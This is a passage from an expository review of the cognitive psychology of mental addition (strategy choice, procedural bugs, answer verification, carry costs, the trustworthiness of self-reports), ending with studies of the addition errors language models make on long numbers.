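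Barrouillet and Thevenot infer that fewer than 20% of these students relied on retrieval, and that the others used some very fast procedure such as running along a mental number line. They argue that differences in practice can't easily explain why 4 + 1 takes longer than 3 + 1, since both are among the easiest sums. But a slope this small doesn't identify the procedure, and classifying each person by a 5-millisecond cutoff must have put some of them in the wrong group. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, suggest that people mistake such fast counting for retrieval. If they do, the percentages from LeFevre and her colleagues are also less trustworthy.

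### Strategy choice in a small neural network

Rahman and Shrager's *A Small Math Model* (2025) rebuilds the earliest version of the theory as a neural network. Jeff Shrager had also worked on the original 1984 simulation with Siegler, which stored its association strengths in an explicit table. In the new version, the strengths are implicit in the weights of a network trained by the same general method as a language model.

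The network counts up and adds with numbers from 1 to 5. As in a language model, it represents each number as a vector that it adjusts during training, and a simplified form of attention learns which parts of the problem to emphasise for each operation. The program can add by direct recall or by finger-counting. Finger-counting relies on the network's learned ability to count up one step at a time, so it can go wrong if the network hasn't learned to count properly. When the program falls back on finger-counting, it trains the network on the answer, much as a child's counted answer becomes a memory in the 1984 theory.

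Rahman and Shrager measure confidence by the entropy of the network's output, which is low when the probability is concentrated on one answer and high when it is spread over several. The formula is

H = −(sum over all answers of p × log2 p)

where p is the probability of each answer. For the invented strengths for 3 + 4 above, this gives about 2.5 bits early on and 1.2 bits after practice. If confidence in a recalled sum is too low, the program counts on its fingers. The 1984 criterion looked at the strength of one recalled answer, but this one takes the whole distribution into account.

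The results resemble the theory's account of children. Finger-counting became more common as accuracy on addition started to rise quickly, then declined to zero, with a few smaller peaks on the way, as recall became nearly perfect. Early in training, the network's answers to 3 + 4 were spread over 3 and 4 (the operands), 5 (the next number after 3 and 4) and numbers near 7 that came from miscounting. After 50,000 training steps, it gave 7 with a probability close to 1. When Rahman and Shrager introduced addition too early, before the network could count well, the two skills interfered with each other, but the network soon recovered.

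This experiment shows that a neural network can reproduce the 1984 theory's main predictions if its designers build in the same strategies. Rahman and Shrager supplied finger-counting and the rule for falling back on it, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network would develop either by itself. The published model also leaves out much of the later theory. They plan to add a wider choice of strategies and, eventually, the discovery of new ones.

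Rahman and Shrager's experiments provide little evidence about large language models. With operands from 1 to 5 there are only 25 addition problems, so the network can memorize every answer, which this theory treats as the expected end of learning. A language model adding longer numbers can't rely on memory, and one that answers directly doesn't ordinarily have a built-in rule to stop and count when its confidence is low. Rahman and Shrager compare finger-counting to the step-by-step working that language models write before an answer, whose results can later become training data. The comparison is reasonable as a hypothesis about training, but their experiments involve no large model, so they provide no evidence that one chooses between recall and written working as a child does.

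## How people add larger numbers: written work, invented methods and estimation

Most people don't know 36 + 59 by heart, so they build the answer from smaller sums. The column method is one way to do this, and it works for numbers of any length. People also add two-digit numbers in other ways, and they can often tell that an answer is wrong without adding.

### Methods children invent

Carpenter, Franke and colleagues (1998), in *A Longitudinal Study of Invention and Understanding in Children's Multidigit Addition*, followed 82 children through grades 1 to 3, interviewing each child five times with tasks on tens and units and on adding and subtracting larger numbers. About 90% of the children used invented strategies. Those who did so before learning standard procedures, such as the column method, understood tens and units better than those who learned the procedures first. They were also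 better at extending what they knew to new situations.

This doesn't show that inventing a method causes better understanding. Children who already understood tens and units well may have been more likely to invent one. Carpenter and colleagues describe their study as an existence proof that children can invent such methods. The 90% figure might be quite different under other teaching.

One common way to add 36 and 59 without columns is to split both numbers into tens and units:

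30 + 50 = 80, then 6 + 9 = 15, then 80 + 15 = 95

The person starts on the left, so the first partial result is already a rough estimate of the answer. There is no separate carrying step, because the extra ten is simply part of the 15. Another way is to replace 59 with a rounder number and correct for it afterwards:

36 + 60 = 96, then 96 − 1 = 95

Both methods depend on treating the 3 in 36 as thirty. In the column method, a child can treat it as a plain 3 and still get the right answer, which may partly explain the difference that Carpenter and colleagues found. Fuson, Wearne and colleagues (1997), in *Children's Conceptual Structures for Multidigit Numbers and Methods of Multidigit Addition*, drew on four teaching projects to classify the methods children devise and the ideas behind them. In their account, children have to connect the spoken number, the written digits and the quantity,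 and can do so in several ways.

Adults benefit from round numbers too. In *Decade effects in mental addition*, Neth and Payne had adults add lists of numbers in their heads. The lists were easier when people could combine numbers to make a round sum, as with 7 and 3.

A person's mistakes can suggest which method they used. Forgetting the carry in the column method gives 85, while forgetting to subtract the 1 after rounding gives 96. But a person who splits the numbers and then forgets the ten from the 15 also gets 85, so the wrong answer alone doesn't always show which method they used.

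### Systematic errors in written addition

Teachers often assume that children who get written sums wrong are being careless. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, argued that students are in fact very good at following procedures, but often follow the wrong one. They called such a fault a bug, by analogy with computer programs. One of their students worked out 328 + 917 like this:

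| Column | Digits | Carry added | Total | Student writes | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 8 and 7 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Tens | 2 and 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 3 and 9 | 1 (left over) | 13 | 13 | 12 |

The student's answer was 1345 instead of 1245. The tens column produced no carry, but the student was still holding the 1 from the units column and added it a second time. Brown and colleagues point out that this could easily happen to a child who keeps track of carries on their fingers and forgets to fold the fingers down again. In the notation used earlier for the column method, the student adds the old carry to the new one,

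c_(k+1) = c_k + floor((a_k + b_k + c_k) / 10)

and writes the whole total in the last column. This rule predicts exactly which sums the student will get wrong and what the answers will be. For 201 + 399, it gives 700 instead of 600. It also gives the right answer to every sum of two two-digit numbers, because the leftover carry never has a third column to affect. A test consisting only of sums like 36 + 59 would therefore give this student full marks.

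Another student had gone through much of the school year with a teacher who thought his errors were random. When a column came to 10 or more, he wrote down the carry and dropped the units digit. He answered 3191 to 2975 + 1828, which should be 4803:

- 5 + 8 = 13, write 1
- 7 + 2 = 9, write 9
- 9 + 8 = 17, write 1
- 2 + 1 = 3, write 3

The sum came from a word problem, and his teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he also had trouble with word problems. Yet he got 17 + 8 right. Brown and colleagues suggest that he used a completely different method for easy sums, possibly counting up from the larger number on his fingers. If so, he chose between strategies much as younger children do on small sums, but one of his was faulty.

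Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, tried to explain why children have these bugs and not others. They suppose that a child has forgotten or never learned part of the correct procedure. On some problems the child then reaches an impasse, where the next step seems impossible, and makes a repair, an improvised change that allows the work to continue. The theory also includes "critics", which reject repairs that would make the answer look unreasonable.

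Suppose a child adding 36 and 59 has never learned what to do with a two-digit column total. The units come to 15, but there is room for only one digit. One repair is to write the 5 and forget the 1, which gives 85. Another is to write the 1 and forget the 5, which gives 81 and matches the second student's bug. Leaving the space blank would also get past the impasse, but a critic might reject that repair because it leaves a gap in the answer.

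This example only illustrates the idea, since Brown and VanLehn tested their theory on subtraction, where a typical impasse is having to take 1 from a column that contains 0. Their catalogue of subtraction bugs came from the work of thousands of students, and they counted a faulty procedure as a bug only if it reproduced all of a student's answers on a test. They acknowledged that children also make slips, which are random errors that no procedure explains. They also acknowledged that the part of their theory that generates incomplete procedures was inadequate.

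### Spotting a wrong answer without adding

Psychologists often show people a sum with an answer and ask whether it is true or false. People take longer to reject a false answer when the split, its distance from the correct answer, is smaller. *Retrieval processes in arithmetic production and verification* gives the example that 4 + 8 = 13 takes longer to reject than 4 + 8 = 17. The finding goes back to Ashcraft and Stazyk (1981).

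This split effect has two main explanations. In Ashcraft's model, people retrieve the correct answer, 12, and then compare it with the one on the screen, which is harder when the two are close. The other explanation is that people can judge that an answer is far too large or small without working out the right one. Zbrodoff and Logan (2000) review evidence for this view, including the finding that people reject answers that are far off very quickly.

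Krueger and Hallford (1984) found that people quickly reject answers that break the odd-even rule. The sum of two numbers is even if both are even or both are odd, and odd otherwise. Since 36 is even and 59 is odd, 36 + 59 must be odd, so 94 and 96 are both wrong. Psychologists had documented this effect much better for multiplication. According to *The Odd-Even Effect in Addition*, Krueger and Hallford's was the only earlier study to test it on sums.

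People don't apply even this simple rule perfectly. UW-Madison's *Even or odd* (2013) describes work by the psychologist Gary Lupyan, who found that adults who knew that only the last digit matters still sometimes misjudged numbers such as 798 as odd. People must also respond to more than size and the odd-even rule. Zbrodoff and Logan report that people are slower to reject 3 + 4 = 12 than 3 + 4 = 11, because 12 is the answer to 3 × 4. Both checks should have made 12 easier to reject, since it is further from 7 and is even when the sum should be odd.

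These checks are also poor at catching a forgotten carry from the units column. That mistake makes the answer to a two-digit sum 10 too small, which doesn't change whether it is odd or even. For 36 + 59, it gives 85 instead of 95, which is close enough to seem plausible. The odd-even rule does catch a forgotten final subtraction in 36 + 60 − 1, which gives 96.

### Exact and approximate addition

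Estimating a sum and calculating it exactly may draw on different abilities. In 1999, a team led by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke tested this with people who spoke both Russian and English. In an example from Down To Earth's *A head for figures*, the exact task was to decide whether 53 + 68 was 121 or 127, and the approximate task was to decide whether it was closer to 120 or 150.

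In the first experiment, eight students practised either exact or approximate addition on 12 two-digit sums, in one of their two languages. Those who had practised exact addition were then slower in the other language and on sums they hadn't practised. Those who had practised approximate addition were about equally fast in both languages and on new sums of similar size. The team concluded that people store exact sums in a form tied to language, perhaps as a sequence of words, and use a sense of quantity for approximate ones. In *Language and number*, Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) reported three more training experiments with bilingual students, who again recalled exact numbers better in the language of training.

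The 1999 team also recorded brain activity while people did both tasks on the same sums. Approximate addition produced more activity in both parietal lobes, in areas that people also use for spatial tasks. Exact addition produced more activity in a left frontal area that is also active when people think of associated words. Electrical recordings showed a difference about 220 milliseconds after the sum appeared, before people had seen the possible answers, so the difference can't be due only to how people choose between them. But people did the exact and approximate tasks in separate blocks, so they may have been preparing differently from the start.

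Further evidence comes from a patient with brain damage and severe language problems, who couldn't decide whether 2 + 2 was 3 or 4 but consistently chose 3 over 9.

This looks similar to how Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the size of 36 + 59 and separately worked out its last digit. But the model combined both results to answer a single question, while the people in these experiments were asked for either an exact or an approximate answer. The experiments show that people have two fairly separate abilities, but not that they ordinarily use both at once to produce an exact sum.

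### The cost of a carry

When people add two-digit numbers mentally, they are slower and make more mistakes if the sum needs a carry. Moeller, Klein and Nuerk (2011), in *Three processes underlying the carry effect in addition*, give the examples 18 + 27 and 13 + 32. Both come to 45, but only the first needs a carry.

Carrying may not be simply an extra step that adds about the same amount of time whenever it happens. In *Categorical and continuous*, Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010) timed 16 men on 96 sums, each with two answers to choose from. Response times rose by about 120 milliseconds for each increase of one in the sum of the tens digits, and by about 44 milliseconds for each increase of one in the sum of the units digits. On this estimate, a sum whose units add up to 16 takes about 220 milliseconds longer than one whose units add up to 11, though both need exactly one carry. After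 accounting for the digit sums, they found that knowing whether there was a carry did not significantly improve the prediction of response times.

The carry itself may still make a sum harder. Its effect is hard to separate from that of a large units total, because sums with a large units total mostly need a carry. In an earlier study with the same sums, the two had a correlation of 0.86. Klein and colleagues think both matter. Using brain scans, they linked the presence of a carry to left-hemisphere language areas and the basal ganglia, and the size of the units total to the intraparietal region, which is also involved in judging quantity.

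An earlier study of two-digit sums, *To carry or not to carry* (2010), found that the difficulty added by a carry depended on the size of the sum, and concluded that carrying isn't a purely mechanical sequence of steps. Klein and colleagues found this dependence on size in their brain scans but not in their response times.

The wrong answers in Klein and colleagues' experiment were off by either 2 or 10, and people found those off by 10 harder to reject. This reverses the usual split effect, probably because people worked out the units digit first. For 27 + 48, the units digits are enough to choose between 75 and 77, but choosing between 75 and 85 requires the tens digits and the carry.

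Other experiments suggest that people work through longer sums from the right. *Cognitive Processing Strategies for Complex Addition* reports that 22 people checking whether such sums were correct went column by column from the units and stopped at the first wrong column. Their average times suggested that they found each column total by counting up, but when analysed individually, nearly half seemed to use a different strategy. In *Cognitive addition and multiplication*, Geary, Widaman and Little found the same order in 100 people, but concluded that the participants retrieved the column totals from memory.

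### Sequential steps and separate checks

The clearest signs that people add sequentially are the bugs in their written work and their habit of stopping at the first wrong column. Both make sense only if people work through the columns in order. Invented methods are also sequential, but they follow a different order, and some avoid carrying, as when someone works out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1.

The split effect and the odd-even rule look more like heuristics, since a person can judge size or parity without calculating the full answer. However, the evidence for both comes from people judging answers they were given. Rejecting 96 because it is even is much easier than finding 95, since many other numbers are odd and close to the right size.

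A person could produce 95 by combining a good enough estimate with the last digit, 5, but none of these experiments shows people doing so. We would expect people who add this way to sometimes get the last digit right but the ten wrong, answering 85 or 105. The column method also gives 85 if someone forgets the carry, but it gives 105 only if they carry 2 instead of 1. Answers that are 10 too large would therefore be better evidence of estimation than answers that are 10 too small.

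## Whether people's reports of how they added can be trusted

Much of what psychologists know about the strategies people use to add comes from asking them how they solved a sum. Siegler and LeFevre both relied on such reports, and in Siegler's data the reports fitted the solution times well. But psychologists have also found many cases where people were sincerely wrong about their own thinking, and some researchers believe that adults who say they remember the answer to 3 + 2 are really counting.

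### People often infer their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When someone asks them for a reason, they look for a plausible cause, as an onlooker would, which may feel to them like remembering.

In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". The researchers had chosen some of the pairs to make a particular answer more likely. For example, they expected "ocean" and "moon" to bring the detergent Tide to mind. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. When the students explained their answers immediately afterwards, they almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall the list. Instead, they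 said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

In another experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everybody denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Bellows tested whether people guess at what influenced their judgments, as an onlooker would. They asked women to read a job application and varied details such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee at her interview. The women rated the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. Onlookers, who hadn't read the application, predicted the same influences from a short description. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the women's reports correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects,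 and the onlookers' predictions at 0.98. For ratings of how much the women liked her, their reports correlated at −0.31, and the onlookers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an onlooker's guess.

Critics who reanalysed this experiment said that Nisbett and Bellows had used the wrong statistical tests and that the women did have some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A bigger problem with applying these experiments to arithmetic is that they were about what causes a preference or an association. A person who adds 36 and 59 in their head usually goes through steps, whereas a shopper may prefer one pair of stockings without going through any.

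Anyone who went to school could guess that a person adding 36 and 59 carried a 1, so the report "I carried the 1" is weak evidence by itself of how they added. "I added 60 and took off 1" is better evidence because an onlooker would be less likely to guess it.

### Reporting what is in working memory

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, thought that most inaccurate reports came from asking people about things they had never attended to. On their account, what a person attends to during a task passes through working memory, which holds only about four familiar items at a time. People can report this information while it is there and can sometimes recall it later. They have to infer anything that never passes through working memory.

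They used arithmetic as an example. Adults look up the answer to 3 + 4, so working memory may hold the 3, the 4, the plus sign and the 7, and there is nothing in between to report. Multiplying 17 by 45 takes several steps, so at various points working memory may hold the 7 and the 45, a carried 3, the partial product 315 and finally 765. The same reasoning gives a prediction for each way of adding 36 and 59:

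| Method | Intermediate results the person could report |
| --- | --- |
| Column method | 15, a carried 1 and a 9 in the tens column |
| Splitting into tens and units | 80 and 15 |
| Rounding 59 up to 60 | 60 and 96 |

Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, describes this debate as typical of the polarised positions on introspection, but the two sides nearly agree about small sums. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of someone who is asked for their mother's maiden name and then how they came up with it. The person can usually say only that it just came to them.

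Practice reduces what people can report. Ericsson and Simon explain that a well-practised process typically runs about ten times faster and that its intermediate results stop passing through working memory. A practised adult could therefore use the same method as a beginner but be able to report less of it. Ericsson and Simon expected people to be able to report steps that last a second or two, but not the simpler automated processes within them.

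They also distinguished think-aloud reports, in which people say whatever they are thinking as they work, from retrospective reports, in which they recall it afterwards. Both can be accurate if people only have to put into words what they had in mind. But if the experimenter asks for reasons, or for things people wouldn't normally notice, people have to filter or infer, which may change how they solve the problem.

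The wording of the question matters too. Someone could answer yes to "did you carry a 1?" without remembering it, so it is better evidence if they mention the carry unprompted. Ericsson and Simon were also wary of asking "how did you do these tasks?" at the end of a long session, because people may answer from general knowledge of how the tasks should be done. In arithmetic, that would usually mean describing the method they learned at school.

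### Whether talking or instructions change the method

Thinking aloud could change how people solve a problem, so even an accurate report might describe a method they wouldn't otherwise use. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thoughts while working with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did (r = −0.03, where 0 means no relationship), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked silently. Every kind of reporting tended to make people slower.

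Talking could still affect particular tasks even if its average effect is near zero. In some later studies, it hindered people on face recognition and insight problems, where the thinking is hard to put into words. Mental arithmetic is more promising because its intermediate results are mostly numbers that people can name. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1966 experiment in which Dansereau and Gregg had one person say each step aloud during mental multiplication. On a wide range of problems, this person was about as fast when talking as when silent. In a later study, two of Dansereau's faster participants began to say only the problem and the intermediate results as they gained practice. They reported that saying everything interfered with their recall.

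Asking for explanations is riskier because it may change how people do the task. In 1962, Gagné and Smith asked people to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. They found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version of the puzzle, which suggests that giving reasons made them plan more. A teacher who asks a child to justify each step of a sum may likewise be changing how the child does it.

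Instructions can also affect the reports themselves. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) gave groups of adults instructions, some favouring retrieval and others favouring working the answer out, before they solved simple arithmetic problems and reported their strategies. The reported strategies shifted with the instructions.

This could mean that people described the same thinking differently to suit the experimenter, or that they changed how they solved the problems. Either way, a figure such as the 47% of larger sums that LeFevre's participants said they retrieved depends partly on what the experimenters told them beforehand. The reports may still be useful, since people could be distinguishing correctly between easy and hard sums, but comparisons within one experiment are safer than the percentages themselves.

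### A shortcut that children used before they reported it

The clearest evidence that people's reports of how they did arithmetic can be wrong comes from Siegler and Elsbeth Stern (1998). They gave second-graders problems of the form a + b − b, such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add 5 and then subtract it, or notice that the answer must be 18. Calculating takes much longer, so a very fast answer suggests that the child used the shortcut, even if the child says otherwise.

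Siegler and Stern followed the children over eight sessions. On each trial they measured strategy implicitly, by solution time, and explicitly, by the child's own account. For almost 90% of the children, solution times suggested the shortcut before they reported it. When every problem allowed the shortcut, 80% reported it within five trials of when their times first suggested it. The delay probably wasn't due to a lack of words, since they could describe the shortcut so soon afterwards.

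Solution time is an indirect measure, and a single quick answer could come from a lucky guess or fast calculation. But chance probably doesn't explain why the fast answers so often came just before children first reported the new method. The reports were also wrong in a predictable way, since children kept describing the old method for a short while after they began using a new one. A few children in Siegler and Jenkins's study also reported their old method when they were already counting on. Reports may therefore be least reliable just after someone changes strategy.

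### Whether adults remember small sums or count

LeFevre's participants said they had retrieved the answers to more than 80% of small sums. By Ericsson and Simon's account, this means only that they noticed no steps. They may have retrieved the answers or used a procedure so automatic that its steps never reached working memory. Barrouillet and Thevenot's data suggest that each step takes 20 milliseconds, so counting to 7 would take 140 milliseconds, far too short for a person to notice the steps. Asking people more carefully wouldn't help, so researchers on both sides looked for other evidence.

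Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol (2007), in *Retrieval or non-retrieval strategies in mental addition*, developed a test that uses neither verbal reports nor the time people take to add. It works like this:

1. A person sees two numbers one after the other, and either adds them or compares them.
2. The person then decides as quickly as possible whether a new number is one of the two they have just seen.
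3. The researchers compare how long this decision takes after adding and after comparing.

Calculating a sum should weaken a person's memory of the operands, because the person has to hold other numbers in mind, while retrieving the sum should leave that memory mostly intact. A large delay in recognizing the operands after adding therefore suggests calculation. Thevenot and colleagues found evidence that people calculate sums with medium-sized numbers, which agrees with what LeFevre's participants said. In a second experiment, highly skilled adults appeared to retrieve the answers to the same sums.

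Metcalfe (2010) suggested that people might instead be slower to recognise the operands because switching from arithmetic to a memory task takes effort. If switching is harder after a difficult sum, recognition would slow down even if the person remembered the operands well. Thevenot, Castel and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying strategies in arithmetic with the operand recognition paradigm*, repeated the test in a way meant to cancel out the effect of switching and still found slower recognition after addition. They concluded that most of the slowdown comes from the strategy people use. Switching may still have a smaller effect, so the test is better for comparing groups of sums than for deciding how one person solved one sum.

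Fayol and Thevenot (2012) found that people did simple additions faster when the plus sign appeared 150 milliseconds before the operands, but showing the multiplication sign early did not help with simple multiplications. They inferred that the plus sign prepares a general procedure, which a person can start setting up before seeing the numbers. If people simply recalled sums and products from memory, both signs should have about the same effect. But the experiment didn't identify the procedure, and the plus sign might help people prepare for addition in some other way.

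Uittenhove and colleagues timed 90 adults on all 81 sums with operands from 1 to 9. Even on sums up to 10 that participants said they had retrieved from memory, times rose steadily with the size of the operands, which the researchers took as a sign of fast counting. They proposed that such counting works only for operands up to 4, because people can attend to only about four items at once.

If this is right, it could matter for teaching, which usually aims for children to stop counting and remember the answers. Fayol and Thevenot expected it to affect national standards for mathematics education.

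### Objections to the counting theory

In a 2018 review, Chen and Campbell argued that the case for people adding by counting was weak. If people count up to the total, for instance, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 should take equally long. Chen and Campbell reanalyzed data published by Uittenhove and colleagues and found that times on the smallest sums clearly didn't fit the counting theory's predictions. They also found no real boundary at operands of 4. A model in which people retrieve answers while similar sums interfere with each other predicted the times very closely.

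The same data can therefore fit retrieval as well as counting, as in the older debates about the problem-size effect. Chen and Campbell (2018), in *Transfer of training in simple addition*, tried a more direct test. Anyone who solves 4 + 3 by counting up from 4 passes through the answers to 4 + 1 and 4 + 2, so practising 4 + 3 should also make those sums faster. This happens in alphabet arithmetic, where people who practise B + 3 (C, D, E) also become faster at B + 1 and B + 2. In three experiments with 108 people, Chen and Campbell found no such transfer from practised sums such as 4 + 3 to 4 + 2 or 4 + 1.

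The lack of transfer is probably the strongest evidence against counting, but it isn't decisive. Adults who count through the alphabet are slow, so they have plenty of room to improve. If adults have been counting through small numbers since childhood, a little more practice may not make them measurably faster.

Baroody replied in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)* that Chen and Campbell's evidence for retrieval was ambiguous too. Supporters of the counting theory objected that Chen and Campbell had reached some of their conclusions by leaving out sums that a proper test needs to include.

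Researchers have since compared the two theories using EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Forty adults solved all the one-digit additions and multiplications except ties, then reported their strategy for each problem. Counting one step at a time is a poor way to multiply, so if people count to solve very small additions but retrieve very small products from memory, their brain activity should differ between the two. The researchers found stronger evidence that it was similar than that it differed. This favours retrieval, but EEG might miss the difference between retrieving an answer and counting for a tenth of a second.

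The evidence for fast counting doesn't seem strong enough to replace retrieval as the usual explanation. The dispute still makes reports of retrieval hard to interpret, because both theories explain equally well why a person would say "I just knew it".

### Agreement with solution times and brain activity

Reports are more convincing when people describe several strategies and another aspect of their performance varies with the strategy they report. But a report can match the solution time even if the person has no memory of how they found the answer. For example, someone might say they knew the answer only because they noticed how quickly they gave it.

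In Siegler's study, the children's times closely fitted the pattern expected from counting on only on the trials where they said they had used it. This is hard to explain if the children were only judging how long each sum had taken.

*Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects in arithmetic* compares people's reports with features of the problem, such as the size of the numbers. In an earlier brain-scanning study, the same researchers had found that people's reports accounted for the difficulty of arithmetic problems better than such features did. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with an onlooker, who could see the numbers but wouldn't know what the person did with them. It is slightly less strict, because an experienced teacher might predict people's strategies better than the size of the numbers does.

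Grabner and De Smedt (2011) compared people's reports with EEG recordings and found that brain activity differed between problems people said they had answered from memory and problems they said they had worked out. They measured changes in the strength of brain rhythms, which can be estimated from only a few trials. The more common EEG method needs an average over 50 to 100 trials, which makes it harder to sort trials by reported strategy. However, people more often report working out the answer when a problem is harder, so some of the difference could reflect difficulty rather than strategy.

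A report from one session is also an uncertain guide to how someone solves the same problem in a later brain scan. In one study, 26 fourth-graders reported how they had solved 100 subtraction and multiplication problems, then solved the same problems in a scanner. The researchers used the earlier reports to decide which scans showed retrieval from memory. But a child may solve the same problem differently the second time, especially after recent practice.

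Tenison, Fincham and Anderson (2014) combined people's reports with solution times and the output of a brain-activity classifier to predict which strategy a person had used. They first gave people a lot of practice on a few problems of two kinds, then trained the classifier to distinguish practised from unpractised problems. It worked within each kind of problem and also when trained on one kind and tested on the other. People took longer on the unpractised problems and calculated the answers more often.

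In *Detecting Math Strategy Use During Learning*, Tenison and Anderson used the same three kinds of evidence to look for intermediate strategies as people move from calculating to retrieving. People partway through this change may not fit either description, and they can't report that if they are only allowed to answer "remembered" or "calculated". This is also the period when Siegler and Stern's children were most likely to describe a method they had just stopped using.

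### When a report is informative

People's reports are more reliable when they describe steps than when they say there were none. If someone says they solved 9 + 6 by working out 10 + 5, they probably had the 10 and the 5 in mind, since it would be odd to invent them. If they say they just knew the answer, they may have retrieved it, counted too quickly to notice, or forgotten what they did. So LeFevre's figures for retrieval are more likely to be too high than too low, unless the instructions encouraged people to describe steps they hadn't used.

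Longer sums should give better reports, because more of the intermediate results stay in mind long enough for people to notice them. Researchers can also check a report against the person's mistakes. Someone who says they added 36 and 59 by rounding 59 up to 60 should sometimes answer 96, but should have no reason to answer 85. Even with long sums, people can report only the steps they noticed. They may be able to say that the units came to 15 without knowing how they got the 15.

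It is best to ask how someone added 36 and 59 immediately after they answer, because working memory holds so little and, by the end of a page of sums, people can easily confuse the working for one with the working for another. It is also best to use neutral words, such as "how did you work that out?", and to accept "I don't know". Asking whether the person carried a 1 suggests an answer, and asking how they usually add invites them to describe the method from school.

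## What models get wrong when they add

Mistakes can also be evidence of how a language model adds, and researchers can collect thousands of them from a single model.

### Accuracy on longer numbers

Bie and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B on sums of two numbers with the same number of digits. Each model got 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." A response containing several numbers counted as correct if any of them was right.

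All six models became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. The larger models generally did better. A separate version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better still, but it sometimes didn't run the code or copied the result incorrectly.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can work through a problem in hidden text before answering. Bie and colleagues don't state how much of this hidden work they allowed, so their results may mix direct answers with sums the models worked out in writing first.

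Newer models add long numbers far more accurately when they reason first. *Sketchpad* (2026) gives results for four models with reasoning set to high, on 20 sums at each of five lengths:

| Model | Correct at 10 digits | Correct at the three lengths in between | Correct at 1,000 digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20, 20, 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20, 20, 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20, 20, 18 | 9 |
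| gpt-oss-120b (open model) | 20 | 20, 10, 0 | 0 |

If a slip is equally likely in every column, getting 17 out of 20 sums right at 1,000 digits means about one slip in 6,000 columns. A person adding by hand would probably do worse. But 20 sums per length is a small sample. The figures also mostly reflect how well the models add when they write out their work, and don't show how accurate they would be if they had to answer at once.

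Networks have trouble with long numbers partly because of how they keep track of position. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 5 digits, then tested them on longer ones. When each position in the text had a fixed label, the best network solved 3.1% of 6-digit sums and none of the longer ones. When the networks used the distance between digits instead, the best versions solved 99.9% of 10-digit sums and 98.3% of 15-digit sums, but at most 21.3% of 20-digit sums. A child who can add 5-digit numbers in columns already knows how to add 6-digit ones. Jelassi and colleagues explain that a network with fixed labels has to learn the rules of addition separately for every position.

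A network of this general kind can add exactly. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote extra neurons and attention heads directly into two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B. In all ten sessions, the modified model solved all 3,000 test sums, which had up to 30 digits, although the agent could run the model only on sums of up to 12 digits. The unmodified 1.5B model solved 63.5% of sums of up to 12 digits, so its ordinary training had not given it a reliable method.

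### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

Bie and colleagues sorted the wrong answers and found that two kinds of mistake explained most of them.

In a misalignment error, the model's answer looks like the sum of the two numbers with one shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 = 679011, but if the second number is shifted one place to the right, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum. They estimate that a random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

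In a borderline carry error, the first wrong digit from the left is off by one, and the column to its right adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry into it. The model has either added a carry when the total was 9 or left one out when the total was 10. For example, 35 + 54 is 89, so an answer in the nineties would be a borderline carry error. So would an answer in the eighties for 36 + 54, which is 90.

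| Model | Share of errors that are misalignments or borderline carries |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were borderline carries, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignments. Some models also produced answers far longer than the correct one, sometimes by thousands of digits.

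The size of the shift seems to depend on how the model's tokenizer splits numbers. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to read digits in groups of three, most often shifted a number by three places, or one token. The Gemini models and Gemma 3, which appear to read single digits, typically shifted it by one place. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. But the models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may help and cause errors mainly when their lengths vary.

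People also misalign numbers sometimes, especially when one is longer than the other. Here both numbers always had the same length, so a difference in length can't explain the misalignment.

Borderline carry errors looked largely like independent random slips. Suppose a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, whatever happened in the others. It then solves a sum with n such columns with probability

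(1 − p)^n

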